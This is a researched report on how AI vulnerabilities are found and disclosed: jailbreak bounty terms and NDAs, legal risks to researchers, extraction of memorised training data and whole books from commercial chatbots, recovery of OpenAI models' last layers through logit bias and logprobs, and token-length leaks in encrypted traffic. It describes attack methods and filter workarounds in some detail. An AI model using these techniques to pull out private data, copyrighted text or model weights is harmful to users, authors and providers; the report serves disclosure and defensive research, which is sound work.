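Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that defeats its safety classifiers. People apply through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of harmful questions and free access to a version of the model with its current protections. A jailbreak has to produce detailed answers across those questions. Anthropic scores the answers with an internal rubric and decides at its sole discretion what to pay.

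OpenAI's bio bug bounties began as temporary programmes. In July 2025, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got all five answered from a fresh chat. In July 2026, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

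These programmes avoid most of Google's difficulties by defining the target narrowly enough to make a jailbreak bounty workable. A fixed set of questions lets the company measure whether a jailbreak works and how much harmful detail it produces, and requiring a universal method excludes the many small variations.

Participants must agree to confidentiality. People in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models under test, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share and publish any data participants submit. OpenAI's terms are similarly broad, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

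Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A successful submission contains a working attack and the dangerous answers it produced, which stay dangerous after the company has blocked the attack. If the test questions leaked, developers and participants could prepare only for them, and the company would have to write new ones. People who have agreed to keep quiet can also get access and information that a company would not give to strangers. And it is hard to tell when the danger has passed, because a fix may block only the reported prompts.

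None of that justifies barring a researcher from ever saying, even a year after the repair, that a universal jailbreak existed and roughly how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Policymakers cannot learn from participants how often the safeguards fail. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share such information with each other, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

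Anthropic's rules for other vulnerabilities are far more open. In its responsible disclosure policy of February 2025, the company supports finders' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. Google's slogan for its bounties is "we buy bugs, not silence". After the US government reportedly had Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model over a cyber jailbreak in 2026, the company opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can join without an NDA. Biological jailbreaks may well deserve stricter treatment than ordinary bugs, but it is less obvious why they need permanent secrecy when cyber jailbreaks do not.

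Strict terms may also put off the people the companies most want to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in this kind of testing but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. They warn that some finders already prefer to post their jailbreaks on X without telling the company first. Anthropic itself has written that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. The terms are also a problem for organisations that insist on publishing, such as Transluce, which would need the company's consent to publish its research.

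Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the weakness is fixed or a set period has passed. It would also let them inform governments and other affected developers. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it withholds nearly everything an attacker could use. The company would mainly lose control over when the public hears that its safeguards failed.

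Under the current terms, an academic who has found a biological jailbreak and wants to publish is probably better off reporting it by e-mail than joining a programme. Researchers who do this give up the payment and free access, and test on an ordinary account under the standard terms of service.

### Legal risk

Developers' usage policies are the most immediate risk to researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks these policies, and a company can close an account without going to court. Losing access halfway through a study can do a research group as much damage as a lawsuit. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen while he was collecting evidence that the generator reproduced near-copies of film stills.

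In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly. It held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money, against his department's rules, had not exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database. Someone who types forbidden prompts into a valid account is in a fairly similar position. However, the Court left open whether limits that exist only in a contract can count, and a company might argue that a safety classifier is a technical barrier. The risk is greater for a researcher who opens a new account after a ban, because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission.

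Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers, and because it addresses security flaws, it may not cover a study of biased or hateful answers.

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting such work.

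The Librarian refused the exemption. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' main difficulties, such as closed accounts, came from companies' terms of service rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not have reopened their accounts. The decision is less unfavourable to researchers than it sounds, because it implies that much of this testing may not involve circumvention. But it gave no firm assurance of this, and researchers who have to bypass a technical control still have no exemption specifically for AI. The next round of exemption decisions is due to end in 2027.

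Most safe harbours depend on the companies. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* to commit to not suing good-faith researchers or closing their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt, which includes some relief from restrictive terms of service.

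Piao, Li and Woods found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the rest. Such a clause does not necessarily cover jailbreaks. In July 2024 OpenAI's bounty terms explicitly protected research on model issues that followed its policy, although the company would not pay for the results. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that complies with its disclosure policy. That policy excludes adversarial testing of its models but invites people to report jailbreaks, which are hard to find without such testing. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and its promise does not mention closing accounts.

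Google's usage policy for generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Brown and Jaycox say this exception lets security researchers, academics and journalists report vulnerabilities through buttons in Google's products. xAI's security.txt policy contained no safe harbour and limited the damages a participant could recover from the company to $200.

A company's promise cannot bind prosecutors or other companies, and the company can usually change it for future research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, so that careless ones remain liable for harm they cause. An organisation with lawyers and written procedures can meet that condition more easily than a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak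 by accident.

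## Memorised training data in ChatGPT, 2023

In July 2023 Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on an unrelated attack when he found that ChatGPT, if given a certain repetitive task, would do it for a while and then produce text that had nothing to do with it. Much of this text was nonsense, but some matched, word for word, the data OpenAI had used to train the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) published the finding that November as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

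Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and they memorise some of it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training passages in a model's weights. Extraction means recovering those passages from the model. Nasr and colleagues call a passage *x* extractably memorised if somebody without access to the training data can write a prompt *p* that makes the model produce it exactly, written Gen(*p*) = *x*. The passage may contain somebody's phone number or a page of a copyrighted novel.

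ChatGPT had seemed unusually unlikely to reproduce its training data. When the researchers prompted it with random snippets from Wikipedia, only 0.02% of its output consisted of copied passages, against at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that had not been trained for conversation. The repetitive task raised ChatGPT's rate about 150-fold, which showed that the chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

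The usual test for memorisation would have missed the problem. It prompts a model with the beginning of a known training passage and checks whether the model continues it correctly. When Nasr and colleagues tried this with the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT, ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them, while a related model completed 75%. They therefore recommend also testing the base model, which has had no chat training. Outsiders could not do that for ChatGPT because OpenAI had not released its base model.

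### How the researchers checked for copying

Chatbots often invent plausible text, so the researchers had to show that these passages were real. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the researchers merged four large public training sets, mostly text from the web, into a 9-terabyte substitute. They indexed it with a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so a computer can look up a passage much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

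The researchers counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. To choose that length, they searched news articles written after the largest training set was compiled for chance overlaps. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

This method misses copied text that isn't in the collection. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 online, but only 70 were in their collection. The method may also overcount. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a match alone does not prove memorisation, because models can also reproduce predictable text that wasn't in their training data. It proposes setting the threshold by how readily a model produces comparable text from outside its training data. The check with news articles partly addressed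 this, but news is less predictable than some of what ChatGPT produced, such as alphabetical lists of countries. Other matches, such as an exact bitcoin address that nobody could guess, are much harder to explain as predictable text.

The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages for $200 in API fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and confirmed that 16.9% contained some that was memorised. They estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte of text with a bigger budget, but this assumes that ChatGPT's memorisation follows the same curve as that of a much smaller public model.

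### Discovery, report and repair

According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' web account of the work, Nasr noticed the behaviour on July 11, but the team did not understand it until July 31, when they found long stretches of the output in a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. They also sent drafts to the makers of the public models they had tested.

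The embargo could not keep the trigger secret, and mainly protected the knowledge that the model's odd output came from training data. In early August several other people came across the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, without realising what the text was. Security staff at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, had found in April that repetitive input could make the models ignore their instructions, and they published that result over the summer.

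Nasr and colleagues thank OpenAI for helping to mitigate the vulnerability, but the fullest public account of what it changed is a Dropbox post, *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024). According to the post, OpenAI began to reject prompts that contained the simplest form of the repetition, though the post is inconsistent about whether this happened shortly before or after Nasr and colleagues' paper came out. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT also began to flag such requests as a violation of its terms of service, which could make it riskier for outsiders to check the fix.

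In January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood found that a close variant still got through the filter and worked on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told OpenAI on January 24. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, confirmed the findings, and had a broader filter running by January 29. Dropbox published on March 19 with OpenAI's agreement, well before the 90 days were up.

Dropbox had weaker evidence of copying than Nasr and colleagues did. The longest match the post lists in its GPT-3.5 example was 43 tokens, below the 50-token threshold. Its GPT-4 example was a passage from the Book of Genesis, which appears on many websites. OpenAI's confirmation is better evidence that the variant worked.

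### Blocking an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

Nasr and colleagues had expected this kind of repair. In their web account, they distinguish a vulnerability from an exploit, which is a particular attack that uses the vulnerability. Their example is a website that pastes whatever visitors type straight into its database commands. A firewall can block requests containing the command for deleting a table, but the site remains vulnerable to other commands until a programmer changes how it handles input.

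The repetitive prompt was the exploit used against ChatGPT. The researchers identify two underlying vulnerabilities: the model had memorised a lot of its training data, and it could stop following its chat training and produce raw text. Filtering prompts fixes neither vulnerability, but it stops readers of the paper from copying the attack as published.

The team then found another exploit that this kind of prompt filter would not stop. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models by training them further on the customers' own examples. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 passages for about $3. Afterwards, 16.9% of its output was part of copied passages that were not among those 1,000, nearly six times the rate of the original attack. The method also worked on GPT-4, for which OpenAI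 gave the researchers special access and free credits. They write that OpenAI had patched the first attack, but that the second seems hard to patch without significant changes to the fine-tuning service, which customers use for legitimate purposes.

They also tried the original approach on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released after the 2023 paper. For $113, they got the model to produce text from 23 training documents. This was far less than ChatGPT had leaked, but the published warning had not completely kept the problem out of a later product, even at the company where several of the researchers worked.

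### Removing duplicates from the training data

A deeper remedy is to make the model memorise less. Models are especially likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and web data contains many repeats, such as licences, press releases and copied articles. Deduplication removes the extra copies before training.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that, on average, models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Between those two points, the rate grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies. Models trained on deduplicated data were considerably more secure against extraction.

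The 2023 paper contains a less encouraging result. Pythia, a family of public models, comes in versions trained with and without deduplication, and Nasr and colleagues extracted text from both. These are their figures for a billion tokens of output from each model:

| Pythia model | Share of output copied | Different 50-token passages found | Estimated total extractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
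| The same, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| The same, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

Deduplication reduced the estimated total by 5% for the smaller model and by almost nothing for the larger one, and the share of copied output rose. The researchers attribute this to the coarse method used for Pythia. If a developer removes only whole documents that resemble each other, a paragraph that appears in a thousand otherwise different documents stays in. The two studies are therefore compatible, but readers can learn little from a developer's statement that it deduplicated its data unless the developer also explains how.

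Even after thorough deduplication, developers often train on the same data several times, which also increases memorisation. Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did so with ChatGPT. A private document can do harm even if it appears in the training data only once. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, say that deduplication is not enough to deal with bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in the data.

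### Whole books, 2025 and 2026

Two years after the ChatGPT paper, researchers were extracting entire novels rather than scattered passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models on thirteen books between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed one.

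Since no model reproduced a long book perfectly, the researchers allowed small gaps but counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book, with each company's response to the researchers' report:

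| Company | Model | Share of book recovered | Cost of continuing the book | Acknowledged the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | Not recorded |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen separately for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more of its memorised text when they started afresh at each chapter. Harry Potter was also an extreme case, as most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

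Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025, and gave them 90 days. They list acknowledgements from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI but not from xAI, which sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak a month later. On November 29 they noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disappeared from Anthropic's chat interface. The model was nine months old, so Anthropic may simply have been retiring it. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. The paper does not say which, so readers cannot tell whether any of the companies fixed the problem.

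OpenAI had blocked Dropbox's variant within five days. The book attack is probably harder to stop with a prompt filter, because a request to continue a story looks much like ordinary use. A company can instead check the model's output against known books. Google blocks some recitation of copyrighted text, but the researchers found ways around the safeguards they encountered.

Reports like this one also carry legal weight that the 2023 report mostly lacked. In two American copyright cases decided in June 2025, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court has since found that memorised text inside a model can be an infringing copy, and OpenAI is appealing the ruling, according to Ahmed and colleagues. A company that confirms an extraction report may therefore help the people suing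 it.

Fine-tuning can also still draw out memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on an ordinary creative-writing task. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but machine-written stories had little effect. The likely reason is that the models had already seen Woolf's novels in their original training, so training on them again reactivated memorised text.

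The paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, should be read with caution because it adds up matches as short as five words over 100 attempts per excerpt. In the tests on unrelated authors, about three-quarters of the matched text was in runs of fewer than ten words. Some results are strong even without the short matches. In GPT-4o's output, matching passages of 50 words or more covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Gemini scored lower on some books because Google's output filters blocked the text, so a filter outside the model can still help after fine-tuning has undone the protection inside it.

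## Recovering part of a model through its API, 2024

Several of the researchers who extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023 then turned to model weights, which companies guard even more closely. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary API requests to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models and the width of three more. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and the other four at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill University.

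Companies reveal little about the design of their models. OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4 from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. It still cooperated closely with the researchers.

### Why the answers reveal the width

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Carlini and colleagues write the whole calculation for a prompt *p* as

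softmax(**W** · *g*(*p*))

Here *g*(*p*) is the hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, and nearly all of the network is used to compute it. **W** is a table of weights with *h* columns and *l* rows, one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying **W** by *g*(*p*) gives *l* logits, *z*₁ to *z*ₗ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, giving token *i* the probability e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + … + e^(*z*ₗ)).

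The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In Meta's first LLaMA models, *l* was 32,000 and *h* was between 4,096 and 8,192. The model computes the *l* numbers in each answer from only *h* numbers, which limits how the answers can differ from one another.

Suppose a toy model has five tokens (*l* = 5) and a hidden state of two numbers (*h* = 2). Three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). Each logit is the token's row of **W** multiplied by the hidden state, so token D's logit for the first prompt is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3.

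| Token | Row of **W** | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| E | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

An attacker sees only the last three columns. The third answer is twice the first minus the second, so it adds no new information, and neither would any further answer. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of answers in which none can be built from the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the hidden size. With a real model, the attacker collects more than *h* answers and finds that the rank stops growing at *h*.

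Computers round their numbers, so a real model's answers don't fit this pattern exactly. The researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much of a table lies along each independent direction, and looked for the point where the values drop sharply. They tested this on six open models, and for five their estimate was within one of the true hidden size. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, the estimate was 757, and the model turned out to use only 757 directions at its normal precision.

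The answers also reveal most of **W**. In the example, the first two answers, placed side by side as columns, equal **W** · **G**, where **G** is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states. The attacker cannot learn **G** from the answers, because a model with **W** · **G** as its last layer, and its other layers adjusted to compensate, would behave identically. When Carlini and colleagues say they recovered the layer, they mean up to this unknown matrix, which is *h* × *h* in general.

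### What the researchers recovered

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs (the logarithms of the probabilities) for up to five of the most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of tokens they chose. Developers use this setting, called logit bias, to ban a word or make one more likely.

Together, the two features exposed everything. If a customer adds a large bias *B* to four unlikely tokens, they join the usual favourite, token *R*, in the top five. The reported logprobs *y* then give the difference between the original logits of *R* and each raised token *i*:

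*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

An attacker who works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time recovers every logit up to a shared additive constant, which does not affect the softmax output. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer requests, because the attacker needs to track only slightly more than *h* tokens.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
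|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the last layers of ada and babbage for under $20 in total. According to one sentence in the paper, this worked on all five models, but the results table lists the recovery as not carried out for the other three, to protect their weights. The widely quoted figure of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore an estimate, and it applies to the cheaper of the two versions.

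The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, weights, less than 2% of the total, and in the 65-billion-parameter version its share is about 0.4%. The method cannot recover earlier layers, because the rank argument works only for plain matrix multiplication and those layers contain nonlinear steps. Knowing a model's width helps a competitor guess its total size, since the two usually grow together. Even so, Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted any precise information about the weights of a deployed model of this kind.

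### Permission, confirmation and deletion

The researchers had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, according to their web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. Anthropic's API, for example, was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias.

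The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting any weights from its models. They had advance approval for only five production models, which are the ones in the table. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the paper contains no extraction results for it, even though most of the team worked for Google.

OpenAI then confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct. The researchers also compared the two recovered layers with the real weights, a check that required the company's help, and found them nearly identical. Afterwards they deleted the data. OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models but let them publish the other three because it had since deprecated those models.

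Deleting the data slightly limited the research. The researchers later devised a test that shows which of two common designs a model uses to rescale its hidden state. They ran it on ada and babbage but could not on GPT-3.5, because they had already deleted the logprobs.

Google changed its API after the 90 days had passed, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The researchers published the paper later that month.

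### The fix and what it cost users

According to the web post, both companies' basic defence was to restrict requests that use logit bias and logprobs together. The attack still worked with logit bias alone, but Carlini and colleagues had found that this cost about ten times as much. At that price, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $2,000 instead of $200, which a competitor could still easily afford.

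OpenAI still accepted such requests. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user worked out that since March 3 the bias had still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the reported logprobs. Customers could therefore no longer see a token's logprob by using the bias to push it to the top. Google's version of the change is less well documented.

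The forum user had been raising the scores of a few chosen tokens so that the list of top logprobs would contain only those. This is a convenient way to find, for example, the probability a model assigns to each answer to a multiple-choice question, and the user had no interest in stealing a model. After the change, the API showed no probability for an answer that didn't make the list on its own. The user first wondered whether an outdated version of OpenAI's software was the cause. In return, OpenAI let the API return 20 logprobs instead of five, which a developer noticed at about the same time in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*

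The paper's other proposals would have cost more or protected less:

- Removing logit bias would stop the attack but also end its legitimate uses. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would keep one of them.
- A developer could build new models with an extra nonlinear step near the end, but the added layer would be enormous.
- An existing model can be made to look wider by padding **W** with extra columns and feeding them random noise. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. This hides the true size but doesn't prevent extraction.
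- Random noise in the logits would blur the result, but could also make the model less useful.
- A cap on logit-bias requests for each prompt would force the company to keep track of what all its customers ask, because one attacker can open many accounts.
- Software could look for suspicious patterns of requests, but researchers have often defeated such detectors.

A later study gives some idea of what users would have lost if providers had removed logit bias. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) adapted open models to mathematical and reasoning tasks by learning one fixed set of biases, without changing the weights. Their method first collects unbiased answers with the probability of each chosen token, and applies the biases later. It never needs logit bias and token probabilities in the same request, so it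 is compatible with the type of restriction that OpenAI and Google chose. OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens per request, as documented in 2023, would be a bigger obstacle, because the learned biases cover the whole vocabulary.

### A second team during the embargo

While OpenAI was still preparing its fix, three researchers at the University of Southern California, who had found the weakness independently, were running much the same attack on its API. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 full answers from gpt-3.5-turbo between February 1 and 19, 2024, for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their paper came out in the same month as the one by Carlini and colleagues.

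Finlayson and colleagues' paper also included the kind of figure that OpenAI had asked the first team to withhold. In their data, the singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only push the measurement up. A model of that width typically has about 7 billion parameters, though it could have many more if it uses only some of them for each token. OpenAI had confirmed Carlini and colleagues' figures, but they could not publish them. Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation, so readers could not check their estimate. The two teams also tested different versions of the model.

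Most of the attack could be assembled from published work, which helps explain why two teams found it at about the same time. Researchers had described the low-dimensional structure of the outputs in 2018. In November 2023, before the first team sent its reports, Morris and colleagues published a way to recover complete outputs with logit bias. Carlini and colleagues cite the second team's discovery as evidence that malicious people would probably have found the weakness too.

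The embargo still worked, since OpenAI's fix was in place before either paper appeared. This was partly luck, because the second team finished its queries two weeks before the fix and had made no promise to the first team's vendors. If it had published immediately, the attack would have been public while it still worked at full strength. A company that receives a report can control when the reporter publishes, but not when anyone else does, so it is safer to treat 90 days as the longest it can wait. OpenAI took about the whole period to change two API settings, which is normally among the quickest kinds of fix. It may have needed the time to work out which customers would be affected.

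The teams also disagreed about whether there was anything to fix. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature because it lets customers check what they are paying for. Each model's answers lie in a distinct low-dimensional space, which works as a signature. If the answers change but the space does not, the company has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the whole space changes, it has probably retrained or replaced the model. In tests on successive versions of the open model Pythia, the signature distinguished even neighbouring versions.

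Finlayson and colleagues concluded that this benefit outweighed the harm and that companies did not need to change their APIs. Their case is fairly strong when only the model's width is revealed, because the width is of little use to a competitor. It is weaker if the last layer turns out to help with other attacks, a possibility Carlini and colleagues left open.

### What APIs expose now

OpenAI still documents both features. Its developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists logit bias from −100 to 100 and up to 20 logprobs per token, but warns that support varies by model. For the newest models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they have switched reasoning off. Developers cannot switch it off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models return no logprobs, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still can. The guide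 gives no reason for the restriction, which may have little to do with the 2024 attack.

Support for log probabilities was inconsistent in between. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token, while GPT-5.2 returned a server error when they requested more than one.

Google at first moved in the other direction. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, with up to 20 alternatives per token, and suggested using them to send uncertain classifications to a human reviewer. Google's newer Interactions API leaves logprobs out. A developer posting as LossFunctionary asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. The reply was that the omission was intended to give developers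 a single best answer, which is a reason of convenience rather than security.

Where the features remain, customers can still use them to extract information about the model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how an OpenAI customer can work out the logprob of any token by searching for the smallest bias that makes the model choose it. The 2024 fix relied on this search taking many requests per token. But Finlayson and colleagues had pointed out that once somebody has mapped a model's output space, others can reuse the map and need far fewer requests for each new answer. In the toy model, anyone who knows the pattern can work out the logits of C, D and E from those of A and B. The map goes out of date, however, when the company retrains the last layer.

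Logprobs alone also reveal some details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could tell from a single request how precisely a model stores its logits. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits can reveal facts about a model's input that the user did not ask about. Predictions of these facts were better than chance but less accurate than predictions made with fuller access to the model.

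Logit bias can leak more than the earlier attacks recovered, even when the API returns no probabilities. Those attacks left one number unknown for each prompt, a constant added to every logit, which softmax ignores. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered it from rounding errors. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so adding the same bias can change which token has the highest logit, depending on how large the original logits were. They used this method to extract the complete last layer of a small open model, again up to an unknown matrix. The basic version assumes that identical requests always produce identical logits, but Finlayson and colleagues had found that OpenAI's API did not always do so.

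Chen and Gong also propose fixing the serving software by having it subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. In their tests, this removed the rounding leak and left the chosen tokens unchanged. It does not stop the slower search for differences between logits, which works as long as customers can set a bias and see which token is chosen.

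## Leaks from network traffic, shared caches and graphics processors

Carlini and colleagues learned about OpenAI's models from the numbers that its API returned. Outsiders can also get information through side channels, which is security researchers' term for leaks through timing, message size or the behaviour of hardware rather than through the output itself. Retraining the model would not fix these leaks, because they come from how a provider sends its answers, reuses earlier work or shares its processors.

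### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole text. TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, hides what each message contains but not how long it is. With the ciphers these services use, encryption only adds a constant *C*:

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + *C*

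Cloudflare, which carries web traffic and runs AI models for customers, gives an example in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. When a model answered a question about Portugal, the first packet was 95 bytes and carried the token "Port". The second was 93 bytes and carried "ug". The wrapping therefore took up 91 bytes, and anyone who could see the packets could subtract that from each packet's size to get the length of every token. That person would have to be on the user's network, such as the same café Wi-Fi, or along the route, such as at the internet provider.

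Many sentences can match the same list of lengths. "She has a ... and a ...", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun missing, has almost 800,000 possible completions. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed the possibilities with two language models. They trained one to infer the first sentence of an answer from a series of lengths, and the other to infer each later sentence from its lengths and the sentence before it. They trained both on a public collection of chatbot conversations, because chatbots tend to open with stock phrases. A version trained on ordinary web text inferred the topic only about 5% of the time.

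Weiss and colleagues say in their abstract that they accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. An earlier version of the paper, which gives these figures as 29% and 55%, shows that they refer only to the first sentence of a response. For whole responses, the researchers inferred the topic 38% of the time and came close to the actual wording about 5% of the time.

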